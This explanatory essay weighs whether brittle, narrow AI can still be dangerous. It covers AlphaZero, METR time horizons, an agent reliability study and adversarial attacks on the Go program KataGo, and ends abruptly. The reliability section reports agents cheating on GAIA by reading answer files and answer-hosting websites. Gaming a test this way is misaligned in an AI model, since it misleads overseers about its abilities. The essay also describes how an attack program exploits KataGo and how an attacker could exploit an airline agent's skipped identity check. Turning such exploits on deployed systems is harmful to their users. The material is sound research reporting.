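# Can brittle, narrow AI be dangerous through copying, speed and search?

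## The dispute and its terms

AI systems that learn from data are known to be brittle and narrow. They fail in unexpected places, do well at one task but badly at a similar one, and often need skilled people to adjust them before they work at all. Some researchers and commentators think these weaknesses keep the danger low for now. Others think a flawed system can still do great harm, because its owner can copy it exactly, run it fast and have it search through many attempts.

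The brittleness view holds that brittle, narrow AI poses little danger. A system is brittle if changes that should not matter, such as a reworded request or a second run, make it fail. It is narrow if it is competent in only a limited range of tasks. Serious harm usually takes many steps against resistance, and a brittle system will fail at one of them. A narrow system cannot take on work that nobody prepared it for. And if each new task needs expert tuning (people choosing the settings, data, reward and tools without which the learning fails), then experts are involved wherever the technology could spread, and they can stop it.

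Holders of the scale view grant most of that but reject the conclusion. A trained system is a file, so its owner can run ten thousand copies of it day and night. The owner can also use search, which means making many attempts and keeping those that pass a check, so the system can succeed even if most attempts fail. Suppose a program breaks into one in every thousand computers it tries. It would be too unreliable to employ as a security tester, but aimed at a million addresses it would open a thousand machines, and the 999,000 failures would do the attacker almost no harm. A narrow system can still be dangerous if breaking into computers is one of the few things it can do.

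In Motherboard's *It's Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI* (2015), a graduate researcher described spending a week failing to stop a language system from stumbling over sentences with the word "and", and called almost all modern AI "equally brittle". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, made the argument more fully in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (October 2017). He argued that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it can do everything else a person with that skill could do. He said each new domain actually required special code, special training data and "a custom learning structure". In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind published a result that bears directly on whether each domain needs its own learning structure.

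### Learning algorithm and trained model

The result was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play three board games. It illustrates the difference between a learning algorithm and a trained model, which are both called "AI". A learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts a model using data or experience. A trained model is the result, a long list of numbers called weights that determine how the program responds to any input. Training means running the learning algorithm to change the weights, while running a model means using the weights without changing them.

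Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from a neural network with random weights θ. For a board position s the network computes two things, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where p gives a probability for each possible move and v is a forecast of the final result. Before each move the program simulates 800 continuations, steering towards moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried much. How often it visited each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it has some looking ahead in it. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules supply the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. The algorithm then shifts θ a little so as to reduce

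(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network forecast the wrong result. The second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those the simulations produced, and the third keeps the weights from growing too big. The network then plays the next games with the new weights. This is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The training used no human games.

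The same loop, with the same network design and almost the same settings, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the shogi champion, in under two. In 100-game matches, the finished versions lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. Brooks's claim that machine learning needs a "custom learning structure for each new problem domain" was therefore no longer true of these three games two months after it was published.

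Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, so the learning algorithm could handle three games but each trained model could handle only one. The chess model cannot play Go at all, because its input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids and a Go position is encoded as 17 nineteen-by-nineteen grids. Anyone who calls AlphaZero narrow or general has to say whether they mean the algorithm or a trained model.

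Training a model also takes far more computing power than running it. The chess training took nine hours, 44 million games and some 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, while the finished model played its matches on a single machine with four. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

### Narrowness as a matter of degree

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021) that AlphaZero could not have learned to invent rockets, because rocket design is not a board game in which the program can play itself and observe its mistakes. More precisely, nobody can give a program the complete rules of a rocket launch, whereas Silver and colleagues report giving AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules of its games. It used that knowledge to work out the position after every move it considered,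 to recognise the end of a game and to score it.

Alexander sensibly concluded that narrowness comes in degrees. At the narrow end he put a formula that scores parole applicants from a few numbers, which it makes no sense to ask to play chess. AlphaZero's learning algorithm is more general because it can learn a whole class of games, but it falls far short of a learner that could take up any trade. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong, which is fair as long as "general" means general over Go, chess and shogi.

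The rocket boundary has since moved. Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, connected language models to a rocket flight simulator and scored their designs on criteria including altitude, structural soundness and cost. Even with repeated feedback, the strongest commercial models of the day scored below an experienced human. A small language model trained by reinforcement learning with the simulator then scored 79.98 on the altitude task, compared with the human's best of 76.57. On a precision-landing task, it scored 95.6 to the human's 91.6, and its rocket landed within 12 metres of the target.

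The comparison favors the model more than it first appears. The human was one veteran of university competitions who had ten attempts, while the model needed about 3,000 simulated flights, and no real rocket was flown. Simonds also had to supply the interface, the feasibility checks and the scoring formula, whereas chess comes with rules that serve the same purpose. Still, the language model had some knowledge of physics and engineering from its earlier training, so it did not have to start with random designs as AlphaZero started with random moves. With a different learning algorithm and a fair amount of human preparation, a model managed a task that had been used in 2021 as the example of what was out of reach.

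People who hold the brittleness view have a good reply, which is that a system can have many skills and still be unable to learn a new one. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of MuZero, a later DeepMind program that plays 57 Atari video games but could not play a 58th. That is true of the trained models. The learning algorithm could learn a 58th game, but it would need a new round of training, while a person would need an afternoon. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* equates general intelligence with fast learning and argues that more data and computing power cannot make up for slow learning.

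Alexander conceded that people get good at chess after a few thousand games. AlphaZero played 44 million, roughly ten thousand times as many, in nine hours. It needed far more games than a person does, but it learned faster than any human ever has. Whether the number of games or the time matters more depends on how hard experience is to get. Simulated chess games cost almost nothing, but test flights are expensive, and many areas of life have neither a simulator nor a way to fail without much harm or expense.

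### The 2021 exchange

Alexander's remarks on rockets came out of a dispute over an opinion piece, *The AI we should fear is already here*, which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published in the Washington Post in July 2021. Acemoglu (2021) argued that nearly all progress in AI had been on narrow tasks and that no AI came close to true reasoning, but that it was doing damage anyway. He said employers were using it to replace workers, the Chinese state to watch Uyghurs, and American courts to help decide on bail. He thought readers should attend to these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

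Acemoglu does not fully belong to either side. In the article, he treats the weakness of AI as a reason to dismiss remote dangers, but also as part of the present harm to jobs. A mediocre technology displaces workers without raising productivity enough to create much new demand for labour, as a spectacular one would.

Alexander answered within days in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021). His main objection was that AI's present harms are no evidence against worse ones later, just as present wildfires are no argument against future famine from climate change. Acemoglu had based his claim about hiring on a study he co-wrote, but Alexander found that it reported no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander also distinguished the worry that bad people will use AI to do bad things more efficiently, as they can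 with any general technology, including electricity, from the worry that superintelligent AI would be "an entirely new class of actor", with aims that people only partly control.

Several readers objected that narrow AI does not lead to that kind of actor. In his second post, Alexander replied that learning algorithms were steadily becoming more general. They had gone from playing Go to playing any board game, were getting close to doing the same with video games, and had begun on writing and art. He expected whole careers to follow. He worried that general-purpose learners would become good at many things, including some that nobody expected or wanted, rather than that a parole formula would wake up. He acknowledged that progress might stall, perhaps over motivation and attention.

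One reader objected with an analogy to gunpowder. An engineer in Constantinople in 1400 might notice that gunpowder weapons keep improving, predict that they will one day destroy whole cities, and call for a safety committee. The engineer would be right about the trend but unable to do anything useful, because nobody had yet heard of uranium. Alexander replied that the choice of comparison determines the conclusion in advance, since a Byzantine would have wasted time worrying about nuclear weapons but not about Ottoman cannon.

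Another reader, who mentioned research experience from advanced university classes, then used the same comparison against the learning algorithms. This reader called them "brittle in training" and said they worked by brute force on tasks for which people had tuned them beforehand, often by tweaking a system until it worked and not reporting the failures. The reader argued that the algorithms could do amazing things but would no more reach general intelligence than a packed tube of gunpowder would reach space, and admitted that nobody could prove this.

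Two replies followed. One writer cited fuel-air explosives to illustrate the saying that quantity has a quality all its own, since enough fuel mixed with enough air does things that a firecracker does not, even though both simply burn. The writer of the other reply argued that gunpowder cannot invent a better explosive, whereas a sufficiently capable network might design a better network, but added that this alone would not suffice for general intelligence.

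The second reply is more serious, and it depends on how much AI research AI can do. The first reply does not show that learning algorithms will become general, but it does show a gap in the comparison with gunpowder. Although gunpowder never put anything into orbit, it brought down the walls of Constantinople in 1453. Even if the reader who made the comparison was entirely right about the technology's limits, the conclusion was about general intelligence, which is a separate question from danger.

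Acemoglu has since changed his mind about part of this. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he said that one would need to have one's head in the sand to think AI a "stochastic parrot" (a machine that strings plausible words together without understanding). He praised its mathematical proofs but also said that it needs "a lot of detailed babysitting". Brooks is still not persuaded that AI systems operate without people either. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he counts three separate crews of humans supporting Waymo's driverless taxis, including gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers left open. The brittleness view that survives in 2026 is less about what AI can do at its best than about how much human attention it needs to do it.

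### What "dangerous" and "near-term" mean

In much of the 2021 dispute, people were arguing about different things because they used "dangerous" in several senses. Three routes to danger should be considered separately. People may use AI to do harm, as in fraud, break-ins or surveillance. A system deployed in good faith may cause an accident. Or AI may speed up its own development until people can no longer control it. The job losses Acemoglu describes fit none of these, because in that case the technology does what its buyers want.

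Brittleness affects misuse, accidents and runaway development differently. It protects least against misuse, because an attacker can discard failed attempts, although a need for expert tuning would still keep many attackers out. Brittleness often causes the harm in accidents, and it helps only if it discourages people from deploying the system. It looks like a real obstacle to runaway development, because research is long, varied work in which small errors accumulate.

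"Near-term" means the next few years, counted from the end of 2026. The limit matters because someone can think today's systems are a dead end and still be alarmed about the future. *Foom & Doom 1*, for example, describes a quite different, brain-like kind of AI, rather than language models, as the likely path to superintelligence. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. By that estimate, a danger that depends on an idea nobody has had yet is not near-term, but one that needs only more copies of an existing model could be. Brooks observed in 2017 that deploying one more piece of software costs almost nothing.

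So a person can consistently take the scale view of one route and the brittleness view of another. One of Alexander's readers did so in 2021. The reader suggested that if a game-winning program like AlphaZero were joined to a text generator, someone might ask the combined system for five statements that would bring down the government of Canada, and get them. The reader considered this a real threat that came entirely from the person asking.

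## Brittleness and uneven ability in current systems

People call an AI system brittle for any of four faults: it fails when a request is reworded, it fails when the same request is run again, an opponent can find and exploit a flaw in it, or it cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. A system can have one of the first two faults without the other. Systems have improved on the four at different rates, and someone who wants to rely on AI should worry about different faults than someone who wants to attack with it.

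### Four faults with one name

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) illustrate the differences with made-up everyday cases, some involving an airline's customer service agent. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a booking database, and works through a task step by step.

The most familiar fault is sensitivity to harmless changes. A travel-booking agent might book the right flight when a customer asks for one to NYC on Friday morning, but book the wrong date when another asks to fly to New York City on "Friday AM". It can make the same mistake if an airline's database update moves the departure time from the first column to the third.

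A flaw that ordinary use triggers only occasionally becomes more dangerous when an opponent chooses the inputs, because the opponent can look for the flaw and use it every time. Suppose an airline's AI agent is meant to check callers' identities but skips the check when a caller offers a booking reference without being asked. Ordinary callers who do this cause no harm, but someone who has discovered the shortcut can guess booking references until one works, then do it again the next day.

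An agent can also give different results on repeated runs of the same task. For example, if five customers send the same refund request under the same policy, the agent might approve three and turn down two.

Finally, a system's confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right. One example is a program that reviews software changes and reports how confident it is in each bug it finds. Its owners let it block a change without human approval when its confidence is above 85%. A month later, they learn that the warnings it gave with 90% confidence were right 55% of the time. If its confidence had matched its accuracy, they could have let it act on high-confidence warnings and sent the rest to a person.

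### The agent reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured three of these faults in commercial models. They limited the study to natural variation and accidental breakdowns, and did not test adversarial attacks. They added a separate group of measures for how much damage an agent does when it goes wrong.

The latest version of the study, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Each model worked on two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors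 in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

The researchers ran every agent on every task five times, then changed the conditions. They had another model rewrite each request in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They injected a fault, such as a time-out or a server error, into about one in five tool calls. They also renamed and reformatted the data, for example changing 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used the results to compute twelve measures, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

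| Group | Measure | What it captures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy left when tools break down |
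| | Environment | Share of accuracy left when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Wording | Share of accuracy left when the request has the same meaning in other words |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success got higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
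| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when they happened |

Outcome consistency works as follows. Let p̂ be the share of a task's runs that succeed. The spread of a pass/fail result is p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest, at 1/4, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the spread by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

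1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) = (2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average of this over all tasks. If all five runs agree, the task scores 1. A four-to-one split scores 0.36, and the refund agent that approved three requests out of five scores 0.04. An agent that fails five times out of five also scores 1, because the measure is about agreement between runs and ignores whether the agent is any good.

An earlier preprint mistakenly used a harsher formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion website, that formula overstated the spread by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, this pushed the score for every task with mixed results below zero, and the formula then rounded it up to zero. A task with one failure in five runs therefore scored no better than a task with two, so the preprint's outcome-consistency figures are too low.

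Robustness is scored as a ratio, so an agent that solves 80% of the tasks as written and 72% after rewording gets a wording score of 72/80, or 0.90. The researchers cap the score at 1 in case the agent does better after rewording. The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers left out safety because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

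Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. All the agents had trouble repeating their successes, so the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds (pass@k) was well above the chance that all of them do (pass^k). From run to run, the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and their costs varied widely.

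Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats almost perfectly, but some did worse when a user rephrased the request. The newer models' stated confidence came closer to their real success rate. Their ability to rank likely successes above likely failures improved on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. The newest models broke rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

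These results have several limitations. The sample of 26 airline tasks is small, and the researchers tried only one set-up of tools and instructions per benchmark. A language model judged the safety violations. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these. The agents also sometimes cheated on GAIA. An audit found that they could read the correct answers from a file left within their reach, and that many had gone straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The final version blocks both routes.

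Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as separate from accuracy. They accept that the distinction disappears at 100% accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, but say that no current model is near that level on realistic tasks. Below it, two agents can have the same accuracy and be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its owner can avoid using it for them, which is impossible if it fails on different tasks each run.

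### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The best-documented case of the fault missing from the Princeton study is in Go. KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo, so that it learned only how to beat that one opponent.

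The first successful attack looked like a technicality. The attacking program scattered a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules in use, those stones kept the territory from counting for KataGo, so it lost a game that human players would have scored as its win. Go players reasonably objected that this had little to do with Go.

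The next attack exploited a weakness in how KataGo plays Go. The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all the stones in it. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings well above human strength. Letting KataGo look much further ahead lowered the attacker's win rate, but KataGo still lost most games even with millions of simulated continuations per move.

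The attacking program plays Go so badly that an ordinary amateur can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned its method for beating KataGo and then used it to win repeatedly without a computer's help during the games. The method also worked on other strong Go programs that different teams had trained.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three ways to repair the flaw. The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun, added hand-built examples of the ring position to the training. In the second, attacker and defender took turns training against each other over many rounds. The third replaced the network with one of a quite different design, in case the original design caused the flaw. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. These won about nine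 games in ten against the first defence and about four in five against the other two, mostly with variations on the same ring.

Go should be an easy setting to defend, because the rules never change, the program is superhuman, and it trains entirely by playing against an opponent. But the attacker had the large advantage of unlimited practice against an exact copy of its target. A company can prevent this by keeping its model's weights private and limiting how often outsiders can query it, though these measures would not have stopped Pelrine, who already knew the attack.

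Both sides of the wider dispute can use this result. It is a very good example of brittleness, since a system at the top of its field cannot handle something a club player would notice. But a weak, narrow program found the flaw by playing an enormous number of games. Exact copies share their faults, so anyone who finds one such flaw can use it against every copy.

### Uneven ability and the time horizon

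KataGo's blind spot is an extreme example of the uneven ability common in AI systems, which are much better at some tasks than at others that look equally hard to people. Researchers often call these abilities "jagged". This unevenness makes it difficult to measure how capable a system is with one number. The best-known attempt, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people.

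Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first has skilled people do each task and times them. It then has the AI agent attempt the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

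p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half. An 80% horizon is shorter: if β is 1, it is a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon may also succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So at least for that model, most of the uncertainty was about which tasks it could do at all,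 and less was about whether it could repeat a success.

The human task times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. These professionals get the same instructions as the agent and have no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time.

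By early 2026 the tests were running short of tasks long enough to measure the best models precisely. The suite that METR introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. She had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she already thought that forecast was much too conservative.

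METR's update of 20 November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time of models' time horizons on METR's largely software tasks at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which means they correctly complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

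The results were weaker on tasks that cannot be checked quickly. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the reliability study, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

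Agents used inside OpenAI showed similar unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that they succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved checking training runs and on 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. The length of a task therefore does not determine whether an agent can do it.

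The pattern fits the way companies train these models. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a software test in seconds, but judging whether a new line of research was a good idea takes longer.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI took four measures of AI progress and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then compared how well each curve predicted later results that weren't used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and Epoch's general capabilities index. The change was best described as a break between older models and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved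 two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. It notes that the three measures that showed acceleration lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

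### Objections to METR's measure

METR rejects the common reading of its chart as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, posts that share the chart imply this reading and often state it outright. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs depend on other people and on background knowledge. METR's researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

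*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI with a September estimate of 26.7 hours. That estimate extends METR's chart using Epoch's capabilities index, and it is close to METR's 27 hours only by coincidence, as the two figures come from different methods. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts those horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively, at 80% success.

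Part of the gap could come from the methods. Naam's comparison relies on an index that METR did not design for the purpose, and Naam considers whether some of the internal tasks were impossible. The stricter success rate does not explain the gap, though. If β is 1, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of almost seven hours, still more than thirty times 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extended chart would predict. This is the strongest evidence against applying METR's figure to ordinary work.

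The difference between METR's tasks and ordinary office work matters less for some kinds of misuse. Breaking into a computer is more like METR's tasks, since the attacker needs little knowledge of colleagues or company history and can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks.

Another objection is that a 50% success rate is a low bar. METR replies that the trend at 80% is very similar to that at 50%, and it expects the same at higher success rates. It has not measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. The similar trend also does not establish how long a task can be before an agent stops being dependable.

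METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly, although some of the times rest on a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), a blogger on the forum LessWrong, reworked the figures to include this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people timed would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its better people, but this has not been tested.

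Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian estimated from the data how human time relates to difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two minutes and 30, but climbed steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the earlier growth in horizons took less improvement in ability than it seemed to. There is no sign of this in these tasks for the recent growth from hours to days.

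### Which faults have shrunk

The agents on Princeton's tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0% accuracy, so we can see which of their other scores rise with accuracy. No comparison of commercial models can isolate the effect of scale, though, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides size.

Agents already handled broken tools and new formats well, so they had little room to improve there. They had more room to improve on rewording, where the four most accurate agents scored between 0.84 and 0.90 and the three least accurate between 0.83 and 0.91. Rabanser and colleagues see modest improvement in the latest models, but these scores suggest that a strong agent loses about as large a share of its successes to rewording as a weak one does.

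Calibration improved the most, from 0.36 for the least accurate agent to 0.80 for the most accurate. Some of that gain follows from higher accuracy alone. An agent that reports 90% confidence after every task is off by 73 points if it succeeds 17% of the time and by 10 points if it succeeds 80% of the time, even if it is no better at spotting its mistakes. Discrimination measures that ability, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54 on it, compared with 0.57 for the least accurate and 0.5 for guessing.

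The four most accurate agents show some progress in consistency across repeated runs. They scored 0.81 to 0.87 for outcome consistency, while all the others scored 0.80 or less. Model size alone does not seem to explain their higher scores, because smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of approaching a task.

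METR's curve could reconcile this with users' experience that AI has become far more dependable. If β is again 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on one-hour tasks half the time, and a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on them 96% of the time. Users would see those tasks become reliable, while tasks that take days would still often fail. The curve describes an average over tasks, so it can't predict reliability on any particular one. On GAIA, reliability hardly changed on a fixed set of tasks, which is a reason not to rely on the curve too heavily.

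There is least sign of progress on flaws that an opponent looks for. The Go program KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to opponents exploiting such a flaw, and neither deeper search nor retraining fixed it. It is uncertain whether these flaws will be as hard to fix in language model agents, but a company whose agent reads email from strangers should assume that some senders will look for its weak points. A criminal who uses agents to attack other people's computers has less to fear from such flaws, unless the defenders study the agents and exploit them.

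## Whether learning still depends on expert tuning

The brittleness view also assumes that AI needs expert tuning. On this view, much of the ability people credit to the algorithm belongs to the experts who tune it. These experts are scarce, take years to train, and can each work on only a few problems at a time. AI could then spread to dangerous tasks no faster than they could prepare it, and they might refuse to do so.

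This argument fails if one round of tuning can serve many tasks, because specialists then do the work only once, or if AI can do the tuning. Most reinforcement learning in 2017 supported the argument well. It has much less support now, although people still make some of the most important choices.

### Hyperparameters and random seeds

A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose before training starts, such as the size of the network or how far each update moves the weights. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights but not the hyperparameters. A random seed is a number that determines a computer's stream of random choices, so changing the seed changes those choices.

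Suppose a program can press two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 1 every time. Button B gives 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing, so it averages 2 a press and is the better choice. The program presses each button k times, where k is a hyperparameter, and from then on presses only the one that has given more. With k = 1, it settles on A whenever its single press of B gives nothing, which happens with about four random seeds in five. With k = 5, it settles on A only if all five presses of B give nothing, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With k = 9, the probability falls to 13%.

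Nine can become a poor setting when the task changes. If B gives 100 one time in fifty, its average is still 2, but nine presses miss the prize 83% of the time. Someone who knows roughly how rare the prize is can choose a better k, but the program has no way to get that information. An expert tuner supplies this kind of knowledge. Real learning algorithms have dozens of settings, and the best value of one often depends on the others.

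### The reproducibility studies of 2017 and 2018

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured how much these choices affected reinforcement learning at the time. They trained four popular algorithms to move simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. They ran each setting with five random seeds, usually changed one thing at a time, and recorded the average reward at the end.

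Changing the size of the network could ruin a result. An algorithm called PPO scored 2,790 on the hopper with two layers of 64 units each, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. TRPO, a closely related algorithm, did slightly better with the larger network, so a network size that suited one algorithm could fail with the other. Henderson and colleagues suggest that PPO could have worked with the larger network if someone had changed other settings to match.

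Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best, yet an algorithm called DDPG failed to learn the half-cheetah task when that number was below 0.01. Results also depended on how an algorithm was coded. Three research groups' published versions of another algorithm, TRPO, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the half-cheetah task with the same settings.

To isolate the effect of luck, the researchers trained TRPO ten times on the half-cheetah with identical settings and different random seeds. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, and a reader who saw only the two curves would have taken them for different algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues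 reviewed had used five or fewer runs.

Somebody also had to pick the algorithm and check what it had learned. Of the four algorithms, DDPG scored highest on the half-cheetah task, with 5,037, and lowest on the swimming task, with 31 to TRPO's 214. A simulated swimmer could score about 130 by curling up and flailing. The score alone didn't reveal this, so the researchers recommend showing the learned behaviour as well as the numbers.

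Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, described the same problems in the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). Irpan trained a program ten times to swing up and balance a pendulum, one of the easiest tasks in the field, and changed only the random seed. Three of the ten runs failed, which by the field's standards still counted as a working algorithm. When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, Irpan told them it couldn't, and thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time. Irpan also collected cases in which the reward was at fault. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, but the arm learned to flip the red block over instead.

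Learning is still sensitive to the random seed. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a system for training simulated robots, includes a test of PPO on a hovering task. Five runs with the same seed had almost identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely. The test covered only one task and a few runs, but Henderson and colleagues tested the same algorithm nine years earlier.

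So expert tuning still made a real difference in 2018. The results are weaker support for the idea that variation between random seeds keeps anyone safe. Henderson and colleagues complain that researchers often published only the best of several runs. That is misleading in a scientific paper, but keeping only the best run is sound practice for someone who just wants a working model. If three runs in ten fail, that person discards those three and copies the weights from one that worked.

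### One configuration for many tasks

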